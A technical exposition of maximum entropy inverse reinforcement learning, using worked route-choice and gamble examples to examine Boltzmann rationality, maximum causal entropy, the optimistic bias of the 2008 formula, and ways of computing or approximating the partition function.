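In an early abstract on the method, Ziebart and colleagues said that MaxEnt is more robust to noise than MMP. The first two rows support this for prediction. Both methods predict that the first driver will most likely take the motorway, but only MaxEnt predicts how often the driver will take another route, and only MaxEnt infers any preference from the second driver's routes. However, the preference it infers is for long journeys. The second driver uses the main road and the back streets equally often, so MaxEnt gives turns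 no weight, and time is the only feature left to explain why the driver uses the motorway more often. Route frequencies help a learner only if the features include the driver's real reasons for choosing a route.

Unlike MMP, MaxEnt also doesn't depend on the units of the features. If the table gave travel time in minutes, the fitted weight on time would be ten times smaller and every probability would stay the same. Adding a penalty on the weights makes the probabilities depend on the units, and the third driver makes a penalty necessary.

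### The demonstrator who never varies

When all ten trips use the motorway, the likelihood has no maximum. The motorway's probability is 0.71 under the weights (1, 1), 0.993 under (5, 5) and 0.99995 under (10, 10). Scaling up the weights always improves the fit, but the probability never reaches 1 because the exponential formula never gives any route a probability of zero. The trips don't determine the direction of the weights either. Scaling up (1.8, 1) also pushes the probability towards 1, but (1.8, 1) and (1, 1) imply different answers about whether the driver should use the tunnel.

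MMP returns finite weights for such a driver, but MaxEnt can estimate how strong the preferences are only if the driver is somewhat inconsistent, and a little inconsistency may not be enough. In this example, the likelihood reaches its maximum at finite weights only if the driver's mean features lie strictly inside the triangle that the three routes form. A driver who took the routes 7, 3 and 0 times would have mean features on the triangle's edge, so the weights would still go to infinity.

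The usual remedy is regularisation. For the driver who always takes the motorway, subtracting (0.1/2)‖w‖² from the average log-likelihood gives weights of about (−0.55, 1.19) and a motorway probability of 0.945. These weights imply that the driver prefers long journeys, for the same reason as in MMP.

Ziebart and colleagues favour a different penalty, proportional to the absolute size of each weight. They take its interpretation from Dudík and Schapire (2006). An average over a few trips is only an estimate, so the learner might let each expected feature differ from its demonstrated average by some small amount. This is equivalent to adding the penalty, with the permitted difference as its strength. A permitted difference of 0.1 gives the all-motorway driver weights of (0, 1.52), which imply that the driver dislikes turns and is indifferent to time. This conclusion is more sensible than the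 previous one, but it comes from the penalty, because the ten identical trips are consistent with both.

### A rule for the learner or a claim about people

Two different ideas lead to the exponential formula. The principle of maximum entropy is a rule for a learner that knows only some averages, and is not a claim about how drivers think. Boltzmann rationality is the assumption that the demonstrator chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × reward). The rationality coefficient β ranges from zero (random choice) to infinity (perfect optimality). *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) notes that psychologists, economists and AI researchers all use this model widely.

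Suppose the coast road was open during the ten trips but the driver never took it. MaxEnt still gives it 6% of trips, and gives only 4% to the back streets, which the driver did take. That is a reasonable forecast if the only information available is the averages of 26 minutes and one turn. As a claim about the driver, it means that in the long run the driver will take the coast road more often than the back streets, and a few hundred more trips could prove that wrong. In that case the learner's expected features would still match the driver's, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee would still hold, but we would lose the reason for treating w as the driver's preferences.

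Even if the demonstrator chooses as MaxEnt assumes, the data determine only the product of the reward and β. As Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, doubling the reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. The data therefore cannot distinguish a careful driver with mild preferences from a careless driver with strong ones. The original MaxEnt method avoids the question by setting β to 1.

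### Why might people choose this way?

One argument goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce, whose choice axiom (1959) implies that the relative popularity of two options does not depend on what else is available. Pitis uses a slightly stronger version, in which the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference d between the options' values. Call that ratio ψ(d). With three options, the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third must equal the ratio of the first to the third, so

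ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂).

If better options are always more probable, only an exponential satisfies this equation, so ψ(d) = exp(βd). The argument fails with just two options, because there is no third ratio to constrain ψ. Luce's own axiom only gives each option a positive score and makes probability proportional to that score, as *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) explains. Setting the score equal to the exponential of the reward is a further assumption.

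Economists reached the formula through random utility. In their account the person always picks the best option, but the value of each option is its visible reward rᵢ plus a private term εᵢ that the observer cannot see. Suppose that the private terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the chance of a value below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ). Option i wins if every other private term falls below rᵢ + εᵢ − rⱼ. Multiplying these chances together and averaging over εᵢ gives

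P(i) = ∫ e⁻ˣ exp(−e⁻ˣ Σⱼ exp(rⱼ − rᵢ)) dx = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ),

which is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. The choice of the Gumbel distribution matters. Pitis cites a 1977 result by John Yellott that, with three or more options and independent, identically distributed noise, no other distribution satisfies Luce's axiom.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that researchers in the two fields developed closely related methods without noticing. In the 1980s, the economist John Rust developed a method that places a Gumbel term on every action in a sequence of decisions. With linear rewards, it leads to the same policy and gradient as the later version of MaxEnt that handles random outcomes.

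A third argument starts from limited ability. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites models in which working out the best choice uses up energy, so people stop before they are certain. Jeon and colleagues offer a simpler derivation based on Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", or settle for a good enough option. They assume that the person's average reward falls short of the best possible by ε, then take the highest-entropy distribution with this average. This distribution follows the Boltzmann formula, with a lower β for a larger ε.

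Jeon and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent. A person who settles for the first acceptable route and then takes it every day is satisficing but is nothing like Boltzmann-rational. The derivation replaces Simon's threshold with an average and uses the entropy principle to determine the rest of the person's behavior, so it makes a rule for handling the learner's ignorance part of the description of the person.

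The arguments also differ on what the driver's other trips mean. If the driver is satisficing, the four trips off the motorway are mistakes. Under the fitted weights, they lower the reward by an average of 0.39 units per trip over the whole record, equivalent to about 9.5 minutes, and an assistant that always chose the motorway would help the driver. If the driver has private reasons, such as a parcel to deliver, none of those trips was a mistake and the same assistant would hinder the driver. Both accounts produce the same formula, weights and likelihood, so the assistant cannot determine from the record of trips which is true.

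### What the formula implies about errors

The model assumes that errors become exponentially rarer as the lost reward grows, at the same rate whether the choice is close or obvious. For the 6–3–1 driver, every extra ten minutes divides a route's probability by 1.5, and every extra turn divides it by about 1.73.

MMP's fit predicts that the driver will ignore the new ten-minute road, which has no difficult turns. MaxEnt does better, predicting that the driver will take it on 57% of trips, but it still puts 26% of trips on the motorway. The motorway takes twenty minutes longer and has no fewer difficult turns, so most people would hardly ever choose it. MaxEnt learned its noise level from hard choices between time and turns, and it assumes the same noise in easy choices.

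The model also assumes that the noise is unbiased, meaning that only reward makes one route more likely than another. A driver who takes the motorway out of habit, or because they have never heard of the main road, will therefore appear to dislike difficult turns.

Finally, trajectories with equal rewards must have equal probabilities. This sounds harmless, but it is the main difference between MaxEnt and its closest rival.

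### Whole trajectories or single actions?

Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, starts with a prior distribution over reward functions and updates it after each observed action. As Arora and Doshi describe, it needs a likelihood for single actions, and Ramachandran and Amir made the probability of action a in state s proportional to

exp(β Q*(s, a)),

where Q*(s, a) is the expected long-run reward of taking that action and behaving optimally ever after. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls this the standard model.

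Using Bayesian inference and modelling the demonstrator at the level of individual actions are separate choices. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists MaxEnt's trajectory model as another likelihood that a Bayesian learner could use, along with models of a person who acts optimally except for occasional lapses. MaxEnt itself returns one reward and a distribution over trajectories. Gammelli and colleagues describe its aim as finding a distribution over reward functions, but their equations define a distribution over trajectories.

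Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two levels with three paths from A to B that have equal reward. Paths 1 and 2 start on the same road and then split, while path 3 is separate from the start. MaxEnt gives each path a probability of one third. In the action-level model, the traveller first chooses between two roads whose best continuations are equally good, so each road gets 50%. The first road then splits, which leaves 25% each for paths 1 and 2 and 50% for path 3. The action-level probabilities can also change with the direction of travel. If the paths meet only at B, a traveller going back to A chooses among three equally good roads at once and takes each a third of the time.

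The action-level model can even make an inferior path the most probable. Suppose path 3 is worse than the others by 0.5 units of reward, and β is 1. The action-level model gives path 3 a probability of 38% and each of the better paths 31%, while MaxEnt gives path 3 23% and the others 38% each. The models differ because the action-level model scores each road only by its best continuation, while MaxEnt sums the exponentiated rewards of all continuations. In the original example, this sum makes the shared road twice as likely as the separate one, so each path has a probability of one third.

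Ziebart and colleagues treat the 50–25–25 split as a defect, which it is if probability should depend only on reward. But people may not behave as MaxEnt predicts. If paths 1 and 2 are nearly identical, a traveller may well see two options rather than three.

Bobu and colleagues tested this with an online experiment in which people chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% of participants went left. A second group saw the same grid with two more paths on the right, both similar to the original right-hand path and just as short. The trajectory-level Boltzmann model predicts that only 23% of this group would go left, because three of the four paths now go right. The observed share was 41%, a statistically significant difference from the prediction even though the group had only 37 people. Bobu and colleagues' own model, which gives less weight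 to a path that has many similar neighbours, predicted 47.5%, which was consistent with the data.

An action-level model would also have kept the left path's probability near one half if the three right-hand paths had shared a first step. But similar paths can split at the first junction.

The way the learner counts options affects the inferred reward as well as the predictions. Suppose the learner's map shows the main road as two parallel streets, each taking 20 minutes with two difficult turns, but the driver regards them as one route. The record still has mean features of (−2.6, −1.0). MaxEnt now fits it by giving the motorway 60%, each parallel street 15% and the back streets 10%, which requires weights of (−0.98, 0.20). The driver who disliked long journeys now seems to enjoy them, although only the map has changed. Treating routes with identical features as one option, as Bobu and colleagues'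 approach does, restores the original weights. If routes are similar but not identical, the learner also has to decide how similar they must be to count as one option.

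## What changes when actions have random outcomes?

The exponential formula in the previous section applies to deterministic worlds. It was sufficient for Ziebart and colleagues' taxi study because they modelled Pittsburgh's road network as deterministic. But a driver can run into a traffic jam, and a robot's wheels can slip. The trajectory then depends on both the demonstrator's choices and chance, and the learner has to distinguish their effects.

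### The approximation in the 2008 formula

The 2008 paper does include a formula for random outcomes. Ziebart and colleagues start from an exact expression. Imagine fixing in advance what every action would lead to in every state. The world is then deterministic, and the exponential formula applies with its own partition function. The exact expression averages these distributions over all the ways the outcomes could have been fixed. There are usually far too many to compute, so Ziebart and colleagues assume that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour, and that the partition function is the same however the outcomes fall. That leaves

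P(τ) ≈ [exp(w · f(τ)) / Z(w)] × Π P(s′ | s, a),

where the last factor is the product of the transition probabilities along the trajectory. The probability of an action is the total probability of all trajectories that begin with it.

A single choice between a safe action and a gamble is enough to test this. The safe action pays 1. The gamble pays 3 or −3 with equal chance, so it pays 0 on average. The only feature is the payoff, and its weight is 1.

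The formula gives the safe action a weight of e¹ = 2.72 and the gamble a weight of ½e³ + ½e⁻³ = 10.07, nearly all of it from the winning trajectory. The predicted probability of gambling is therefore 10.07 / (10.07 + 2.72) = 0.79. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator who compared average payoffs would gamble with probability e⁰ / (e⁰ + e¹) = 0.27.

Increasing the possible loss from 3 to 100 leaves the prediction at 0.79, because the losing trajectory already contributed almost nothing. Gleave and Toyer explain that the formula treats the demonstrator as able to get a good outcome by accepting a "log cost", the negative logarithm of that outcome's probability. The formula values the gamble at log 10.07 = 2.31, which is almost exactly the prize of 3 minus the log cost of log 2. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes the same error as assuming that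 the agent has some control over the environment's dynamics. In the example, the formula implies that 99.8% of gambles win, although the true figure is 50%.

The exact expression has a related problem. Its partition function is 22.8 if the gamble will win and 2.8 if it will lose, so it is badly wrong to treat the partition function as constant here. Without that assumption, the probability of gambling falls to 0.45, the average of 0.88 when the gamble will win and 0.02 when it will lose. Only a demonstrator who knew the result beforehand could gamble with probabilities that depend on it.

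These errors also affect what the learner infers. If the demonstrator compares average payoffs and takes the safe action 73% of the time, no weight on the payoff makes the 2008 formula predict the safe action more than about 51% of the time. A small weight makes the predicted choice nearly random, and a large one makes the formula favor the risky action because that action can pay 3.

The approximation is more accurate when outcomes vary less. For small variations, the formula overvalues an action by about half the variance of its reward. With the weights fitted to the 6–3–1 driver, if the motorway takes 20 or 40 minutes with equal chance instead of always taking 30, the formula overvalues it by the equivalent of about two minutes of travel time. If the motorway takes 10 or 50 minutes, the error grows to about seven minutes.

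### Maximum causal entropy

Random outcomes also complicate the choice of which entropy to maximise. Gleave and Toyer split the entropy of a trajectory into the uncertainty of the transitions and the uncertainty of the actions. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the transition part "bonus entropy". Maximising the total favours actions with unpredictable results. In the example, the coin toss would add log 2 to the value of gambling and raise the probability of gambling from 0.27 to 0.42, even if the learner used the correct odds.

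Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, keep only the second part. Causal entropy is the uncertainty of each action given only what has happened so far:

H = E[ −Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

The learner looks for the policy with the highest causal entropy among those whose feature expectations match the demonstrator's. The transition probabilities are fixed, so the learner can change only the policy. As before, the multipliers w on the matching constraints act as reward weights. Write f(s, a) for the features of one step. For a given w, the policy has to maximise

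E[ Σₜ ( w · f(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ) ) ].

The solution comes from working backwards:

1. At the last step, only the current action matters. This is the same problem as choosing among routes, so each action has a probability proportional to exp(w · f(s, a)).
2. Substituting these probabilities back in gives the value of being in state s at the last step: V(s) = log Σₐ exp(w · f(s, a)).
3. One step earlier, an action earns its own reward and then leads to a random next state. Its value is its reward plus the average of V over the possible next states.
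4. The choice at that step has the same form as the choice at the last step, with this value in place of the reward. The argument therefore repeats back to the start.

The results are the soft Bellman equations,

Q(s, a) = w · f(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over next states s′,

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a),

and the policy

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) ).

At the last step the sum over next states is zero. With discounting, γ multiplies that sum. The equations are "soft" because the second line has a log-sum-exp where the standard Bellman equation for optimal planning has a maximum, as Ziebart and colleagues point out.

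In the example, the state after the coin toss is worth 3 or −3, so Q is 0 for the gamble and 1 for the safe action. V at the start is log(e⁰ + e¹) = 1.31, and the probability of gambling is exp(0 − 1.31) = 0.27.

The 2008 formula corresponds to a different first equation, which Levine also derives:

Q(s, a) = w · f(s, a) + log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp V(s′).

The original maximum entropy equation exponentiates the values of the next states before averaging them, so one very good outcome can outweigh several bad ones. The repaired equation averages the values before exponentiating. When each action has only one possible outcome, the two equations are identical.

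In a deterministic world, multiplying the action probabilities along a trajectory cancels the intermediate values and leaves exp(w · f(τ) − V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state. This is the original formula, with Z = exp V(s₀). With random outcomes, the reward in the exponent becomes the trajectory's reward minus its luck, which is the total amount by which the states reached were better than the average of what could have happened. Winning the gamble is 3 units of good luck and losing it is 3 units of bad luck, so the reward in the exponent is 0 for both trajectories.

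### Which guarantees survive?

Maximum causal entropy keeps the main guarantees of the deterministic method. A policy that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations still gets the same average reward as the demonstrator, and the gradient has the same form. The function to minimise is now V(s₀) − w · f̄, which is still convex because averaging and log-sum-exp both preserve convexity.

Ziebart and colleagues show that the forecasting argument also holds for a forecaster who predicts each action knowing only the past. They note that methods which maximise other kinds of entropy and then average over future states, such as their 2008 method, lack this guarantee.

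When actions have random outcomes, two trajectories with the same total reward are no longer always equally likely under the maximum entropy model, because their transitions can have different probabilities.

The guarantees also require that some policy can match the demonstrated features, which may not be true in a small sample. Suppose the demonstrator gambles three times in ten and wins every time. The average payoff is (7 × 1 + 3 × 3) / 10 = 1.6, but no policy can average more than 1. If the learner tries to match 1.6, the weight on payoff goes to infinity. Gleave and Toyer point out that matching features is equivalent to maximum likelihood only if the demonstrations follow the transition probabilities exactly, which finite samples might not do. Replacing each recorded result with its average under the known odds solves the problem. The average payoff is then (7 × 1 + 3 × 0) / 10 = 0.7,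 which gives a finite weight of log(7/3) = 0.85.

The fix also assumes that the demonstrator knows the odds and cares only about averages. If a demonstrator who loves risk gambles 79% of the time, the method infers a weight of −1.31 on the payoff, which implies that the demonstrator dislikes money. Giving each payoff its own feature would let the learner represent a taste for risk, but would require it to estimate more weights.

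### Another justification for the original formula

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the 2008 formula need not be an approximation. It is the exact answer to a different question. Let q(τ) be the product of the transition probabilities along a trajectory, including the probability of its starting state. This describes the environment alone, with no preference for any action. Among all distributions p that match the demonstrated features, Snoswell and colleagues choose the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q,

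KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(τ) log( p(τ) / q(τ) ),

which measures how far p departs from q. Setting the derivative to zero, as in the deterministic case, gives

p(τ) = q(τ) exp(w · f(τ)) / Z(w).

This derivation does not assume that randomness has little effect on behaviour or that the partition function is constant. The likelihood still has no false maxima when transitions are random. The derivation also shows that relative entropy IRL, a later method, solves the same problem with a baseline policy added to q.

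But the derivation doesn't remove the optimism, because p can be any distribution over trajectories, including one that no policy could produce. The demonstrator who chooses the safe action 73% of the time averages a payoff of 0.73. The best p matches that average with a weight of only 0.05, although the true weight is 1, partly because 58% of gambles win under p. A learner that follows the corresponding policy in the real environment will gamble 49% of the time, win only half of those gambles and average 0.51. This policy doesn't match the demonstrator's features, even though p does, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee no longer applies.

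The remedy is to allow p to vary only through the policy. The transition probabilities in p and q then cancel, leaving

KL(p ‖ q) = E[ Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ] = −H,

so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising causal entropy. Levine makes the same correction in the planning problem, where the reward is already known, by requiring the agent's dynamics to match the real ones.

In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues had earlier described their 2008 treatment as approximate and proposed maximising entropy relative to the uncontrolled environment. In words, this objective is almost the same as Snoswell and colleagues', but Ziebart and Maas's solution averages over next states, as the repaired equations do. The difference comes from whether the transition probabilities are fixed.

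Recent work still uses the original formula. Gammelli and colleagues give it for environments with random outcomes in their 2026 textbook. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) presents it as the trajectory distribution of the optimal maximum entropy policy, which is generally true only in deterministic environments. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses causal entropy instead.

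### Margin methods plan with averages

The maximum margin methods don't have this optimistic bias. Ng and Russell's inequalities compare the average value of the next state under each action, and Abbeel and Ng compare feature expectations, which are also averages. When outcomes are random, MMP uses an ordinary MDP planner to compare policies by expected reward. In the example, the gamble's possible prize of 3 counts only as part of its average of 0. If the demonstrator always takes the safe action and the required margin is 1, the smallest weight that meets the margin is 1, and with that weight the planner chooses the safe action.

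Luck in the demonstrations can still mislead a margin method. Suppose the safe action pays 1, the gamble pays 0 on average, and the only demonstration is a gamble that won 3. If the learner records the payoff of 3, the smallest weight that scores the gamble 1 higher than the safe action is 0.5. Under that weight, the planner chooses the safe action, so it fails to reproduce the demonstration. If the learner records the average payoff of 0 instead, the weight has to be −1. The planner then gambles, but only because the learner has inferred that the demonstrator prefers lower payoffs.

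Planning with averages also doesn't help when the demonstrator makes mistakes. Ziebart and colleagues compared MMP with maximum causal entropy on a simulated helicopter with random dynamics. They added noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller and recorded five demonstrations of 100 steps each. MMP's controller performed poorly under the true cost. Ziebart and colleagues attribute this to the fact that no cost function had an optimal trajectory that matched the demonstrated features. The optimal controller for the cost learned with maximum causal entropy did better than the demonstrations. The experiment tested noisy demonstrations more than random outcomes, because with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and this kind of noise, the best controller is the same with or without the randomness.

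## Why is the trajectory likelihood hard to compute, and how is it approximated?

To fit MaxEnt, the learner needs the partition function Z, and the number of terms in Z grows exponentially with the length of the trajectories. With two actions at each of 50 steps, there are 2⁵⁰ terms, or about 10¹⁵. A computer that added a billion terms per second would take 13 days, and the learner would have to recompute Z after every change to the weights.

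### Adding up the trajectories exactly

Trajectories overlap, which allows a shortcut. Suppose a driver passes 50 junctions in a row and at each one chooses between two streets that both lead to the next junction. The good street has a reward of 0 and the bad street a reward of −1. Each trajectory's exponentiated reward is a product of 50 factors, so the whole sum factorises:

Z = (e⁰ + e⁻¹)⁵⁰ ≈ 6.3 million.

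The best trajectory, which has no bad streets, contributes only 1 to Z. Most of Z comes from trajectories with about 13 bad streets, because there are so many of them.

On a real map the actions lead to different places, so the learner keeps a running total for each state. For trajectories of T steps in a deterministic world, the calculation has two passes and a final step:

1. The backward pass computes βₖ(s), the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all ways to continue from state s for k more steps. It starts from β₀(s) = 1 and uses βₖ₊₁(s) = Σₐ exp(r(s, a)) βₖ(s′), where s′ is the state that action a leads to. At the starting state s₀, β_T(s₀) = Z.
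2. The forward pass computes αₜ(s), the same sum for all ways to arrive at s after t steps. It starts from α₀(s₀) = 1 and adds up αₜ(s) exp(r(s, a)) over all the actions that lead to each next state.
3. The probability of taking action a in state s after t steps is then αₜ(s) exp(r(s, a)) βₖ(s′) / Z, where k = T − t − 1 is the number of steps left.

The learner multiplies these probabilities by the features of each step, sums the results to get the expected features, and subtracts those from f̄ to get the gradient. The backward pass is the soft Bellman recursion without the logarithms, since log β is the soft value V. When outcomes are random, the 2008 formula multiplies each term by its transition probability.

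Snoswell and colleagues give a version whose running time is proportional to the number of actions, the length of the longest demonstration and the square of the number of states. Trajectories of different lengths would otherwise need separate backward passes, and the time would grow with the square of the length. They avoid this by adding a dummy state where finished trajectories wait without reward, so that all have the same length. This made the algorithm about 10 times faster on a grid with 16 states and about 100 times faster on one with 64. On a road map of Porto with 292,604 road segments, training took about eight hours on a 24-core workstation.

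Large rewards can also make the exponentials overflow, since a standard double-precision number cannot hold e⁷¹⁰. Programs avoid this by storing logarithms and subtracting the largest term c before exponentiating:

log Σ exp(xᵢ) = c + log Σ exp(xᵢ − c).

### When the sum is infinite

If trajectories can have any length, Z may be infinite. Suppose two loops start and end at the same junction, and each costs c per lap. There are 2ᵏ ways to drive k laps, so the laps contribute Σₖ (2e⁻ᶜ)ᵏ. This sum is finite only if c is greater than log 2, or about 0.69. A positive cost therefore doesn't guarantee that Z is finite, because the number of trajectories may grow too quickly with length.

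This can happen during training even if the final weights are sensible. Learners often start with weights of zero, which put no penalty on laps, and the first gradient step for the 6–3–1 driver makes long journeys attractive. Setting a maximum journey length keeps Z finite, and the algorithm by Snoswell and colleagues sets it to the length of the longest demonstration. Gleave and Toyer note that the soft Bellman equations still have a unique solution over an infinite horizon if the discount factor is below 1.

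### An error in the original algorithm

Snoswell and colleagues proved that the algorithm in the 2008 paper and its 2010 revision can compute the wrong expected features for the 2008 formula. Ziebart confirmed to them that both algorithms are approximate. Most online implementations follow these algorithms.

In a simple case, every action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, the starting state is chosen the same way, and only A has a reward, of 1. The 2008 formula gives more probability to trajectories that visit A, so it puts the traveller there e / (e + 1) = 73% of the time. The published algorithm turns the backward pass into action probabilities and applies them with the real transition probabilities, which gives 50%. This is wrong for the formula but correct for a real traveller. The exact algorithm gives 73%, so like the formula it overestimates how often chance takes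 the traveller to A.

Even so, the exact algorithm did much better on FrozenLake, a small benchmark in which an agent crosses slippery ice. Snoswell and colleagues computed the best policy for each learned reward and measured how much value it lost under the true reward, summed over all states. With 50 demonstrations, the loss was 55 for the exact algorithm, 634 for the 2008 algorithm and 597 for the 2010 version. They did not test maximum causal entropy.

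On the Porto map, the 2008 algorithm was about ten times worse at predicting the roads taken than assuming the shortest route. Every turn in the model has only one possible outcome, so overestimating the chance of favorable outcomes cannot explain this. One remaining difference is that the 2008 algorithm uses the same action probabilities at every step, while the exact probabilities depend on how many steps are left.

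### Where exact computation fails

The two passes compute a total for every state. A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, and allowing only ten values for each gives 10¹⁴ states. The passes also require a model of where each action leads, which a robot handling unfamiliar objects may not have.

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) represents the reward with a neural network and still needs no sampling in a small known world. The learner uses dynamic programming to compute the expected number of visits to each state under the model, subtracts these numbers from the demonstrator's visits, and backpropagates the differences to update the network. But it has to solve the planning problem again after every update, and the function it minimises is no longer guaranteed to be convex.

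Rules about whole trajectories can also stop the passes from working. *X-MEN* (Ding and Xue, 2022) gives the example of a rule that at least half the states on a trajectory must lie in a certain area. The allowed continuations then depend on earlier states as well as the current one. The learner could include a count of past visits to the area in the state, but each additional rule of this kind multiplies the number of states.

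### Using a short list of paths

The simplest approximation replaces all possible trajectories with a list S:

Z ≈ Σ exp(w · f(τ)) over the trajectories τ in S.

Summing over a list of paths requires no model of the world beyond the features of those paths. In pairwise comparisons the sum is exact, because there are only two options. Otherwise it is always too low, because every missing term is positive. In 2013, Kuderer and colleagues listed only the observed trajectories, according to *Diversity in Action* (2020), which infers the rewards of several interacting agents.

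Leaving out paths that nobody took discards evidence. Suppose again that the coast road was open during the driver's ten trips. If the list of paths omits it, the fit is unchanged, and a difficult turn is as bad as 13.5 minutes of travel. If the list includes it, the weights are (1.79, 1.10), and a difficult turn is as bad as about 6 minutes. The original weights predict that the driver will take the coast road on 17% of trips, while the new weights predict 6%.

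If the list contains only one demonstration, that demonstration has probability 1 whatever the weights are, so the learner gets no information about them.

### A Gaussian around the demonstration

When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, Z is an integral. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, replace it with an integral that has a known solution, a technique called the Laplace approximation. Take a demonstration that consists of one number x, and let g be the slope of the reward at x and −h its curvature. Approximating the reward near x by a parabola turns its exponential into a Gaussian curve, so

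Z ≈ exp( r(x) + g²/(2h) ) × √(2π/h).

The log-likelihood of the demonstration is then

−g²/(2h) + ½ log h − ½ log 2π.

The first term penalises rewards that put the demonstration on a slope instead of at a peak, and the second favours a sharp peak. With many actions, g becomes a list of slopes and h becomes a matrix. The calculation then takes time proportional to the cube of the path's length, or proportional to the length if the learner also approximates the dynamics as linear.

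The method needs smooth rewards and known, deterministic dynamics. It is also undefined if the demonstration lies in a valley, where h is negative. Levine and Koltun therefore first add an artificial reward term that makes every demonstration a peak, then gradually remove it. A demonstration exactly at a peak causes the same problem as the driver who never varies, because scaling up the reward always raises the likelihood.

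The approximation leaves out every other peak. If a path on the far side of an obstacle is just as good as the demonstrated one, the estimate of Z is half its true value. If the other path has 5 more units of reward, the estimate is too low by a factor of about 150.

Levine and Koltun consider this an advantage. The method assumes only that the demonstrator could not improve the path by small adjustments, so it can learn from a driver who takes every corner well but chooses a poor route. But it learns nothing from the choice of route, which is the only evidence available for the 6–3–1 driver, whose routes are separate alternatives.

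### Drawing trajectories at random

Importance sampling estimates Z from M random trajectories. If q(τ) is the probability of drawing trajectory τ, the estimate is

Ẑ = (1/M) Σⱼ vⱼ, where vⱼ = exp(r(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ).

Dividing by q corrects for drawing some trajectories more often than others, and Ẑ equals Z on average if q gives every trajectory a nonzero probability. The same weights can be used to estimate the expected features in the gradient as Σ vⱼ f(τⱼ) / Σ vⱼ.

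The learner doesn't have to know the transition probabilities, because they appear in both the 2008 formula and the probability of drawing the trajectory, and so cancel. It can therefore collect samples by running a robot or a simulator. But the estimate has the same bias toward favorable random outcomes as the formula.

The choice of q matters a great deal. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) reports that Boularias, Kober and Peters used a uniform distribution in 2011. In the example with 50 junctions, this means flipping a coin at each one. A typical sample then has 25 bad streets, while Z comes mostly from trajectories with about 13. Only about one sample in 2,100 has 13 or fewer. By the usual measure of effective sample size, about 16,000 coin-flip trajectories are equivalent to a single draw from the MaxEnt distribution.

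The ideal q is the MaxEnt distribution itself. Every vⱼ would then equal Z, and one sample would be enough, but the learner would need Z to compute q. In guided cost learning, Finn and colleagues approach the ideal gradually by repeating three steps:

1. Run the current controller and add its trajectories to the collection of samples.
2. Use the collection to estimate the gradient, and update the reward.
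3. Improve the controller slightly under the new reward, with a bonus for randomness and a limit on how far it can change.

Because the samples come from several controllers, the weights use the average of those controllers' probabilities as q. Finn and colleagues show that leaving the weights out, as some earlier work suggested, makes the estimate inconsistent, so it does not converge to the right answer as more samples are collected.

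*Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) instead fits the cost by gradient ascent with sampled control sequences. If the step sizes shrink suitably, this converges to a point where the gradient is zero, but for a neural network that point may not be the best fit. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses importance sampling to estimate Z. According to the paper, earlier methods with neural networks needed several long demonstrations and many sampled trajectories.

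Ding and Xue sample trajectories by adding random constraints, each of which removes about half of the remaining trajectories, until only one is left. For any non-negative quantity, the average over these samples is guaranteed to be within a chosen constant factor of the true average. However, a solver has to find trajectories that satisfy all the constraints, which can be very hard.

### Why sampling errors matter

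Although Ẑ is correct on average, log Ẑ is too low on average. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the logarithm curves downwards. Overestimating Z therefore raises the logarithm by less than underestimating Z by the same amount lowers it.

In the three-route example, Z is 0.494 under the fitted weights, so log Z is −0.71. If the learner samples one route uniformly at random, Ẑ is 0.889, 0.444 or 0.148, depending on the route. These values average 0.494, but their logarithms average −0.95, which is 0.24 too low. The error falls to 0.12 with two samples and about 0.02 with ten.

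Because the log-likelihood subtracts log Z, underestimating log Z makes the estimated log-likelihood too high on average. The error is larger for rewards whose highest-scoring trajectories are missing from the samples, so maximising the estimate favours those rewards.

The learner can exploit such a gap without limit. Suppose it draws the main road once and the back streets once, but never the motorway. Consider the weights (−c, 0), which imply that the driver likes long journeys. The driver's average reward is 2.6c, while both samples have a reward of 2c. The estimated log-likelihood is therefore

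2.6c − (2c + log 3) = 0.6c − log 3,

which grows without bound as c increases. The true log Z is at least 3c because of the motorway, so the true log-likelihood is at most −0.4c.

Finn and colleagues report that their objective often became unbounded when they used small batches of samples. They fixed this by adding the demonstrations to the samples. In the example, this adds the motorway to the sum, so the estimated log Z eventually rises by 3c as well. Computing the weights then requires the probability of each demonstration, which is unknown, so Finn and colleagues approximate the demonstrator's distribution with a Gaussian.

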